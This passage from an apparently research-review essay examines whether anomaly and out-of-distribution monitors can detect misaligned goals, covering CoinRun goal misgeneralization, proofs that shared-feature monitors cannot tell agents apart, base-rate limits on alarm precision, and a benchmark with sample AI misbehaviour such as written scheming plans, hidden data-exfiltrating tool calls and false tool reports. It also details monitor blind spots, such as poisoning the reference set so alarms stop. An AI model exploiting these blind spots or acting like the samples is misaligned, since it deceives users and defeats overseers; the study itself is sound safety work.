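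Guérin and colleagues then asked how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would add. They used the known labels to simulate one in 54 combinations of network and dataset. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images came from categories that the network had no label for, so it could only get them wrong. Even then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of these tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed more with brightened, blurred or adversarial images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, also describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

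An anomaly is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than of an error. Guérin and colleagues could check each of the network's answers against a correct label, but a goal has no such label, and a model with the wrong goal may get every answer in the data right.

### Two agents with the same alarms

A short proof makes the problem exact. Take two agents, A and B, that share an encoder φ, the layers that turn a screen image x into features. They differ only in their final layers, h_A and h_B, which turn the features into moves:

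$$\pi_A(x) = h_A(\phi(x)), \qquad \pi_B(x) = h_B(\phi(x))$$

Agent A heads for whatever activates the coin feature, and agent B for whatever activates the wall feature. On the training levels the coin is always beside the wall, so the two agents make the same moves and meet the same images. A monitor fitted to either agent therefore has the same reference features, and hence the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For any new image,

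$$d_A^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu) = d_B^2(x)$$

Neither h_A nor h_B appears in the formula, so the coin without a wall, which scored 80 in the earlier two-feature example, scores 80 for both agents, even though one is about to collect the coin and the other is about to run past it. A developer who had only the alarms on a shared set of images could not pick out the misaligned agent better than chance. The class-conditional and Relative Mahalanobis versions have the same problem because they also use only the features and the reference data.

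The proof covers only monitors that read the shared features, so a monitor that reads layers inside h_A and h_B might give different scores. It also doesn't cover Sastry and Oore's Gram method, whose reference ranges depend on the network's answer. But using the answer may not help in CoinRun. If the coin is behind the agent, the intended behaviour is to turn back for it, which the training levels seldom required, while running right is the most common answer. A monitor that compared answers with features could therefore flag the agent with the right goal.

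The alarms could also start to differ over the course of a level, because different moves lead to different images. Agent B would eventually stand at an end wall with no coin beside it, which never happened in training, while agent A would already have finished the level. That difference would be informative, but a developer could get the same information more easily by checking whether the agent had collected the coin.

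Real networks come close to this construction. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the policy and the value estimate come from separate final layers on top of one shared convolutional network. The policy used going right as its proxy for the coin, while the value estimate used the end wall. Both proxies were built on the same features, so a monitor applied to the shared network would have given one score for both.

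In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) changed which cue a network relied on without changing its encoder. They used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling landbirds from waterbirds in which 95% of the training pictures show the bird on a matching background. After ordinary training, a network got 98.1% right on average but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, so it was relying on the background. They then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set in which the four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, and the average fell to 94.2%.

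The proof requires A and B to behave identically on the training data, whereas the two versions of this network behave differently on the training pictures. But the features entering the last layer are exactly the same in both versions. With the same reference set, a Mahalanobis detector that uses those features would give every picture the same score before and after the change, even though the network had largely switched from relying on the background to relying on the bird.

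### Whether training leaves a mark on the features

One objection is that real training adjusts the whole network at once, rather than attaching different final layers to a finished encoder. An agent that pursues coins should therefore develop different features from one that pursues walls. If so, the monitor's alarms for the two agents could differ too.

There is good evidence that a network's features depend on what it learns to use. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. In some datasets, two of these properties always pointed to the same answer, much as the coin and the wall do in CoinRun. After training networks on these images, the researchers froze them and tested how well a simple classifier could read each property from their activations. One of the two properties was always much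 easier to read than the other, with colour easier than shape and shape easier than texture. The less readable property was sometimes harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted the answer perfectly.

Kirichenko and colleagues' own results also support this in one case. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by an object's texture when texture and shape conflict, and their network went by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so retraining the last layer alone could not remove most of the preference for texture.

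For a correlation monitor, however, many differences between encoders make no difference at all. Suppose that a second network's features are Mφ(x), where M is any invertible matrix. The mean becomes Mμ and the covariance matrix MΣMᵀ, and the new score is

$$(M\phi(x)-M\mu)^{\top}\,(M\Sigma M^{\top})^{-1}\,(M\phi(x)-M\mu) = d^2(x)$$

Because the matrices cancel, training could double the strength of the wall feature and shrink the coin feature to a hundredth of its size without changing any score. This no longer holds under Müller and Hein's remedy, which divides each feature vector by its length. Training can change the ordinary score only by doing something that a linear map cannot undo, such as discarding all information about the coin.

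Networks that rely on the wrong cue may have similar features to those that rely on the right one. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined a training method that improves a network's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. Most of the improvement came from how the last layer weighted the features, and little came from better features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks keep spurious features even after they have learned the intended one well. By analogy, a CoinRun agent that pursues coins may still have a good wall feature, so a missing wall could trigger its monitor just as it would for an agent that pursues the wall.

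Where training does affect the alarm, it could make it larger or smaller. If an agent that goes for the wall has suppressed its coin feature, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks sometimes suppressed the property they did not rely on, a moved coin might produce a much larger alarm in an agent that pursues the coin than in the one that goes for the wall. A developer who took larger alarms as a sign of misalignment would then suspect the wrong agent.

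The objection therefore shows only that a signal could exist. Showing that one does would still require the paired comparison missing from Melo's experiments, and success with one pair of models would not guarantee success with the next. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested a range of anomaly detectors on language models and found that some worked well on particular tasks but none worked on all of them.

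### How many alarms would be real

Suppose that a signal does exist, and that a monitor catches half of all misaligned cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. These are plausible figures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports a recall of 43.1% at that false-positive rate for one combination of a Mahalanobis detector with a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. Suppose also that one case in 10,000 is misaligned, where a case is an occasion on which the model might act on a wrong goal. The chance that an alarm is real is then

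$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.5}{0.0001 \times 0.5 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.005$$

Of a million cases, 100 are misaligned, and the monitor flags 50 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. About one in 200 flagged cases is therefore misaligned.

Even if the monitor caught every misaligned case, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. To make half the alarms real with the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.005%, or one harmless case in 20,000.

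Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from two break-ins. If a detector caught all of those records and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do, and expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore the system's alarms.

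The same arithmetic applies to today's language models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks, and when 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts were real. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, also depended on which harmless runs the testers included. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% with ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. A correlation monitor should face many such hard cases, because any unusual but harmless input is one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models as monitors, assumes a much higher base rate of 8%, which makes high precision easier to reach, but none of the models it evaluates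 combined a miss rate of at most 25% with a precision of at least 70%.

Even the one-in-200 figure is favorable to the proposal, because it is based on the assumption that misaligned cases trigger alarms 50 times as often as harmless ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 50. Agents A and B trigger alarms at the same rate on any given set of images, so the multiplier is 1, and an alarm does not help a developer tell which of the two agents they have.

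A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful, since a rare catch can be worth a lot of wasted checking. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through the costs for a customer-service system in which a monitor reads a language model's features and a senior agent reviews the replies it flags. A missed error costs $50 and an unnecessary review $0.42. With errors in 2% of replies, the best monitor cut the cost by 99.1% compared with having none. If only one alarm in 200 were real, the same prices would mean spending about $84 on false alarms to avoid a $50 loss. Spending $84 would be well worth it to prevent a larger loss, such as a deleted database or a leaked password.

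### The monitor as a tripwire

The best argument for correlation monitoring does not depend on identifying the model's goal. The model could learn either the intended goal or a proxy because both lead to the same actions in training. Any input on which they lead to different actions must therefore be missing from the training data. If a monitor stopped the model on every such input, a wrong goal would never cause harm, and the developers would not need to know whether the model had one.

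The shared-encoder proof leaves this defence standing. A tripwire is supposed to stop agents A and B alike. What it needs is that the set of inputs on which they would act differently lies inside the set that the monitor flags:

$$\{x : \pi_A(x) \neq \pi_B(x)\} \subseteq \{x : d^2(x) > t\}$$

where t is the alarm threshold.

Robotics already uses monitors in this way. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that assumes its vision network's errors will stay within a set bound. (MPC is model predictive control, in which a robot repeatedly plans its next moves.) An OOD detector predicts when the errors will exceed the bound, so that the robot can switch to a fallback plan without having to work out what went wrong. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, suggests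 that for some purposes, including guarding against deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and apply extra oversight to them. After an alarm, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the case that caused the trouble. ARC adds that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because people may be unable to judge the flagged case.

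For a tripwire to protect against a wrong goal, three conditions have to hold:

1. The features register the difference between inputs on which the goals agree and inputs on which they come apart.
2. People can sort harmful departures from harmless ones at a bearable cost.
3. The misaligned processing is absent from the reference set.

An input that separates the two goals must be new in some way, but so is almost every input, and the features may not reflect the difference. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even ordinary test images fall outside the range spanned by the training images. The monitor can only work if the separating inputs are far from the training inputs in feature space, which depends on what the network learned, as Li and colleagues showed with their dogs and cats. In CoinRun, the agent that most needs monitoring may be the one with the weakest coin feature.

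The base rate matters when separating harmful departures from harmless ones. A tripwire has to stop Shah and colleagues' well-behaved agent each time the agent meets a coin near the start of the level, and someone must then decide whether to let it continue. In a game these stops do no harm. An assistant that stopped at every unusual request would be much less useful, and the company running it would be under pressure to raise the threshold. How well the tripwire works also depends on what the reviewer can see. Running past a coin is easy to recognise as a failure, but the reviewer may approve an action that looks reasonable and is wrong only in its purpose. The robot's designers have an easier task because they can measure how far a vision network's errors exceed a bound and tune the detector to match.

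The reference set must meet this requirement because the monitor treats whatever the set contains as normal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used test of OOD detectors in which the images the detector was supposed to flag included a category the network had been trained on. The AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, and rose to 0.911 once the researchers corrected the mistake.

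Builders can remove reference cases they know are bad. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor meant to catch a network's errors should not learn normal operation from training images the network misclassified. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised a simple monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68.

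The CoinRun agent collected the coin in every training level, and the computation that sent it right was active each time. The builder therefore has no separate set of wrong-goal examples to remove. The monitor counts that computation as normal and can respond only to the unfamiliar scene. Training data may also include cases in which the intended and learned goals conflict. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent had to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in the region. A monitor fitted to those mazes would have counted going to the wrong place as normal.

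## A test on an agent that had learned the wrong goal

A tripwire can only work if the network's features change when the intended goal and the learned goal require different actions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of this condition in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They took a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right, moved the coin, and let the agent ask for help whenever a detector raised an alarm.

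### Asking for help when unsure

The experiment used two agents, both trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weak agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. The expert trained on levels with the coin in random places and stood in for a human supervisor. The weak agent then played levels with the coin moved. If a detector's score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the agent's move for that time step. Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 randomly generated levels and scored the agent on how often it reached the coin.

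A detector that raised constant alarms would leave the expert to play the whole game. Trinh and colleagues therefore compared detectors at equal shares of time steps on which the agent asked for help.

Five of the detectors used only the agent's scores and probabilities for its next move. The network gives each possible move a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The agent then draws a move at random according to those probabilities. One detector triggered when the highest probability was low, and another when the highest logit was low. Two more triggered when the drawn move had a low probability or a low logit, respectively. The fifth triggered when the entropy, −Σ p log p over the moves, was high, which happens when the probabilities are spread evenly.

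The thresholds came from the training levels. For example, one threshold was the value that the agent's highest probability for any move fell below on 20% of training steps. On the altered levels, each threshold triggered on nearly the same percentage of steps as in training. Moving the coin had therefore not lowered the agent's overall confidence in its moves.

With each of the five detectors, the agent scored higher than it did without help, even when it rarely asked for help, and no detector was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent had registered that there was no coin and that the level was not ending. A simpler explanation is that the agent never saw an end wall without a coin in training. An agent in CoinRun can turn round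 and go back, but a detector that triggers only after a mistake is of little use when the mistake can't be undone.

### Looking for an unusual scene

Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect the misplaced coin as soon as it appeared. They used Deep-SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a separate network to map all normal examples close to a single point. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the builder first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then reconstructs it. The average of the compressed normal examples becomes the centre c. The builder then discards the reconstructing half and trains the compressing half, f, to minimise

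$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f_W(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W^{l}\rVert^2$$

where W^l holds the weights of layer l. The first term pulls normal examples towards the centre, and the second keeps the weights small. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from c. A network that sent every input to c would make the first term zero and detect nothing. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent this collapse as a recurring question for such methods.

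Mahalanobis distance rescales the features by a fixed formula, whereas Deep-SVDD learns a transformation that can bend the feature space as well as stretch it. However, Deep-SVDD's objective doesn't guarantee that the transformation will preserve the relation between two particular features, such as the coin and the wall.

Trinh and colleagues fitted one Deep-SVDD detector to the screen images from the weak agent's training levels and another to the agent's latent features, taken from the penultimate layer of its network. The latent detector did clearly better than the raw-image detector, which barely outperformed the action-based ones, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters.

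However, an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at each step did about as well as the latent detector and significantly better than the action-based ones. Random requests probably work because many of them come early in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The latent detector also made the agent ask throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin, so its advantage over the action-based detectors is not evidence that it was responding to the coin.

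### Help policies trained on the altered levels

To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to decide at each step whether the weak agent or the expert should move. The coin was moved in the training levels, which gave the policies information that no detector would have before deployment. Both policies did far better than every detector and the random baseline, and even beat the expert playing alone.

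| Input to the help policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

*Share of time steps on which each policy asked for help, from Trinh and colleagues.*

The policy that used screen images had learned to hand control to the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that used the agent's features seemed not to use the coin's location and handed over control near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy even for a policy that could not detect coins.

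Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence. If they are right, no monitor that reads only those features can recover it. Let x be a screen with a coin and x′ the same screen with the coin erased. If the features φ(x) and φ(x′) are identical, every possible scoring rule s gives

$$s(\phi(x)) = s(\phi(x'))$$

This applies to Deep-SVDD, Mahalanobis distance and any future detector that uses the same features. A larger reference set would not help either, because the numbers the monitor receives contain no information about the coin.

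The result is less decisive if the features retain a faint trace of the coin. Write δ for the difference φ(x) − φ(x′). Then the two Mahalanobis distances can differ by as much as

$$|d(x)-d(x')| \le \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Suppose the coin shifts the features by only 0.01, in a direction along which the reference data have a standard deviation of 0.001. The right-hand side is then 10, so the trace could greatly change a Mahalanobis monitor's score even if Deep-SVDD missed it. Trinh and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

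The evidence that the latent features omit the coin entirely is also indirect. Asking near ledges earned the feature-based policy plenty of reward, so it may have had little reason to learn to use a weak coin signal. The ledge strategy also doesn't obviously explain why the policy asked less often when a coin was present. If coins often lie on ledges, it should have asked more often. A better test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the latent features whether a coin is on the screen.

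### Other evidence that agents represent the object

The coin-detecting feature that Hilton and colleagues describe in *Understanding RL Vision* may not contradict this conclusion, because they found it in the third of five convolutional layers, roughly the middle of the network, whereas Trinh and colleagues read the penultimate layer. Hilton and colleagues found the later layers much harder to interpret and thought that the features there were mixtures of several objects. A network could therefore detect the coin in its middle layers and lose most of that information before choosing a move.

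The networks and games also differed. Hilton and colleagues used the original version of CoinRun and designed a network with fewer convolutional layers to make its features easier to interpret. They trained the network for about 2 billion time steps.

Even in that network, the coin feature may have depended on the coin's usual surroundings. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. When the team behind the original CoinRun demonstration ran Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with the coin moved, it too ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. The team also looked for features in images from such levels. They found several that grouped coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that detected coins regardless of context.

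A monitor attached to a middle layer might therefore have done better than Trinh and colleagues' latent detector. But a feature for an object would not show that the agent pursues that object. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

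Of the 128 channels in one layer about halfway through the network, eleven tracked the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The agent therefore represented the cheese's location and used that information, yet sometimes went to the corner instead.

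Developers could vary the coin's position in training to encourage an agent to represent the coin, but the results of Shah and colleagues suggest that this would fix the agent's goal as well as the monitor.

### When asking for help can prevent a catastrophe

Better features would still leave the question of when an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a mathematical answer. In their model, an agent receives an input x_t at each of T time steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action that the mentor would take. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps safely, so the agent's regret is

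$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy and y_t is what the agent does.

The first theorem shows that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps as the number of steps T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

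The second theorem is positive. It applies if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes, and if similar inputs call for similar actions. The second requirement, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant L. Using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x can then cost no more than L times the distance between them. Under these conditions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

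The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. Before it acts on a policy's proposal, it looks for a nearby input at which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it queries the mentor. It also queries the mentor at random, because it learns only from the mentor's answers. Since the check depends on the proposed action, it could treat two agents with identical features differently, which a Mahalanobis monitor cannot do.

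But the guarantee fails if the features omit the coin. Two scenes that differ only in whether there is a coin behind the agent could then have the same features, which would make the distance between them zero. Local generalization would require the mentor's action in one scene to be exactly as good in the other, but the mentor would turn back if the coin were there and keep going if it weren't.

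The bound also becomes very weak when there are many features. With n features and T steps, the regret bound is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 512 features, halving the bound would take about 2^1025 times as many steps. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful at that scale.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in environments where some errors are permanent. The proof still assumes local generalization, so the agent must be able to recognise when a situation differs from earlier ones in a way that matters.

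### Beyond one small agent

Trinh and colleagues' experiment covers one game, one training algorithm and a small network, and its expert is another trained agent rather than a person. A later paper by much of the same group, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compares 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that include grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms.

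No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, though Danesh and colleagues used Deep-SVDD's default settings. When they trained help policies directly on the test environments, in 15 of the 19 the policies that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The agent's features are therefore weak in other environments too, not only when the coin is moved. But this benchmark varied the difficulty of the CoinRun levels, not the coin's position, so they mainly tested whether an agent could get help with tasks beyond its skill.

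Newer work suggests that what an agent neglects depends on its whole training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to pursue coloured shapes, often one object and then another. If the second object shared its colour or shape with the first, agents valued its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. They measured the agents' choices, not their internal features, and did not test detectors. Still, the finding fits the idea that when following one cue already earns reward, such as the wall, an agent can have little reason to learn about another, such as the coin.

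The strongest reply to Trinh and colleagues is that large pretrained models represent far more than a small agent trained from scratch on one game. A model trained on internet-scale data almost certainly has features for coins, whether or not they matter to its current task. Such a model is therefore much less likely to lack features for a familiar object entirely, though this may not hold for subtler differences. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found that larger ones learn more of the features needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but that this improvement with size is extremely slow when the two are similar.

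A monitor may also receive the right feature but have no way to identify it as important. The screen images in Trinh and colleagues' experiment contained every coin, yet the raw-image detector gained almost nothing from them. The help policy that used the same images learned to respond to the coin because its training rewarded it for reaching coins in unusual places. A monitor fitted only to normal data lacks that information.

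## Tests on misaligned behaviour in language models

Large language models are a fairer test of correlation monitoring than CoinRun because their features are richer. In one set of experiments, researchers fitted a monitor to ordinary safe conversations and counted how many unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour it flagged. In another, researchers trained models to answer by a faulty rule in some contexts, then tested whether a monitor could detect from the models' activations when they were using that rule.

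### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

A guard model learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so it may miss a kind of harm that none of its examples contain. This weakness is hard to measure in commercial guard models because their makers have trained them on vast collections of known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on failures left out of that set. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

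The training set has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took users' messages from a public collection, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had a second model judge how harmful each reply was. They then trained general-purpose language models to label the conversations as safe or unsafe. The seven test sets contain other kinds of failure:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant complies.
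- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a nonexistent tool exists, or reports that a tool worked when it had returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant takes an extra action and doesn't mention it. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
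- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning sets out a hidden, harmful plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

The first four sets contain unusual prompts, while the last three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies. To check that the failures were new, the researchers used a language model to search samples of the training data for each one. It found matches in at most 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations, and usually in under 1%. Most of these matches were false positives.

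For the correlation monitor, Feng and colleagues used the safe training conversations as the reference set and the guard model's final-layer activations as the features. They added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's own score:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + w\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The researchers chose the largest weight w that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This rule requires no examples of unfamiliar failures, which a developer wouldn't have, but it limits how much the distance can contribute. They then set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set.

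### What the distance added

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about nine billion parameters. The last column adds perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
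| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

*Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, from Feng and colleagues.*

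Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, though an appendix gives 43.1% for the same combination. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already caught. Average recall on the seven unfamiliar sets alone rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

How much the distance improves recall depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it added only 1.2 percentage points to average recall, but at 2% it added 12.2.

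Recall stayed below 10% on both sets about tools and on insecure code. To look for an explanation, Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions in which a larger guard model's activations varied. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and so did the sycophantic and controlling ones. The researchers suggest that the network had collapsed distinctions that its training didn't require, much as Li and colleagues' image classifier represented dogs like cats. The tool and code conversations lay further from the line. Their recall rose more in relative terms, but from near zero, for instance from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code.

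Feng and colleagues argue that OOD detection should nevertheless be a standard part of monitoring. Developers can't foresee every failure, and an OOD detector doesn't need an example of a failure to catch it. It also takes little compute. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both detectors, reached an average recall of 36.7%, while one with 32 billion parameters and no detector reached 36.0%.

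The obvious alternative is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. When the researchers trained the Gemma guard model on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh, recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for Mahalanobis distance. Recall was 81.6% on scheming but only 1.9% on insecure code. Some of the test sets resemble one another, especially the two about tools, so part of this gain came from training on data similar to the test data. A developer who has labelled examples of related failures should use them, but the researchers have a good case for adding a detector for failures the examples don't cover.

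### Features of the guard model, not of the actor

The features in these experiments come from the guard model, which processes a finished transcript, so the score doesn't depend on the internal state of the model that wrote the replies. Two models that wrote the same words for different reasons would get the same score. The results therefore concern misbehaviour that is visible in the text, not the goals of the model that wrote it.

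To count as scheming, a transcript must disclose or imply a hidden agenda and state that the assistant should be careful to avoid detection. In one example, a user threatens other drivers. In its written reasoning, the assistant plans to lead the user into danger without making it obvious, and it then suggests a calming walk along the side of the road. Anyone who read that reasoning would know that something was wrong. A deceptively aligned model, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, would have strong reason not to write such a plan down. The 47.7% recall on scheming therefore applies to models that write down their plans to deceive.

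The guard model's training also mattered. When Feng and colleagues measured distance in Gemma's activations before any safety training, average recall was at most 40.0%, barely better than the guard model alone. Although the distance calculation uses only safe conversations, the features that made it useful were learned from labelled harms.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To test for false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless conversations, the researchers machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4% of them, compared with 1.8% of the conversations that contained insecure code, apparently because the Swahili text was much further from the reference data.

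Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The formula for the distance helps to explain how so few examples can have such an effect. Suppose that the Swahili conversations lie a distance y from the mean along one direction, in which the n original reference conversations have variance λ. Adding k Swahili conversations raises that variance to about λ + ky²/n, so the direction's contribution to the squared distance becomes

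$$\frac{y^2}{\lambda + k\,y^2/n} < \frac{n}{k}$$

Swahili's direction can now contribute at most n/k, however far away Swahili is. With k = 20 and n at most 85,164, the limit is about 4,300. Feng and colleagues give a typical range of 50 to 100 for distances, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so Swahili no longer stands out by orders of magnitude.

If 20 misaligned conversations of one kind accidentally got into the reference set, they could stop the monitor from flagging that kind of misalignment, just as the Swahili examples stopped it from flagging Swahili. The researchers didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili. Once the monitor treats Swahili as normal, catching them would depend more heavily on the guard model.

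### Models with a faulty rule

A monitor that reads the acting model's own activations is closer to what Melo proposed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such monitors on models they had trained to answer questions in two ways. The questions cover topics such as arithmetic, science and city populations, and each prompt contains a person's name. For example, a prompt might ask whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. For some names the model learned to answer correctly, and for others it learned to apply a rule that is only sometimes right.

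The first version of this test used only the names Alice and Bob. Monitors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but *MAD Research Update* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection), from Johnston and Belrose's research group EleutherAI, points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying the name in the prompt. The team therefore made up 16 names that, like Alice, call for correct answers and 16 that, like Bob, call for the faulty rule.

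The reference set contained only correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Both the correct and the faulty test cases therefore had new names and harder questions, so a monitor couldn't separate them just by detecting a change. The extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition (arithmetic with remainders).

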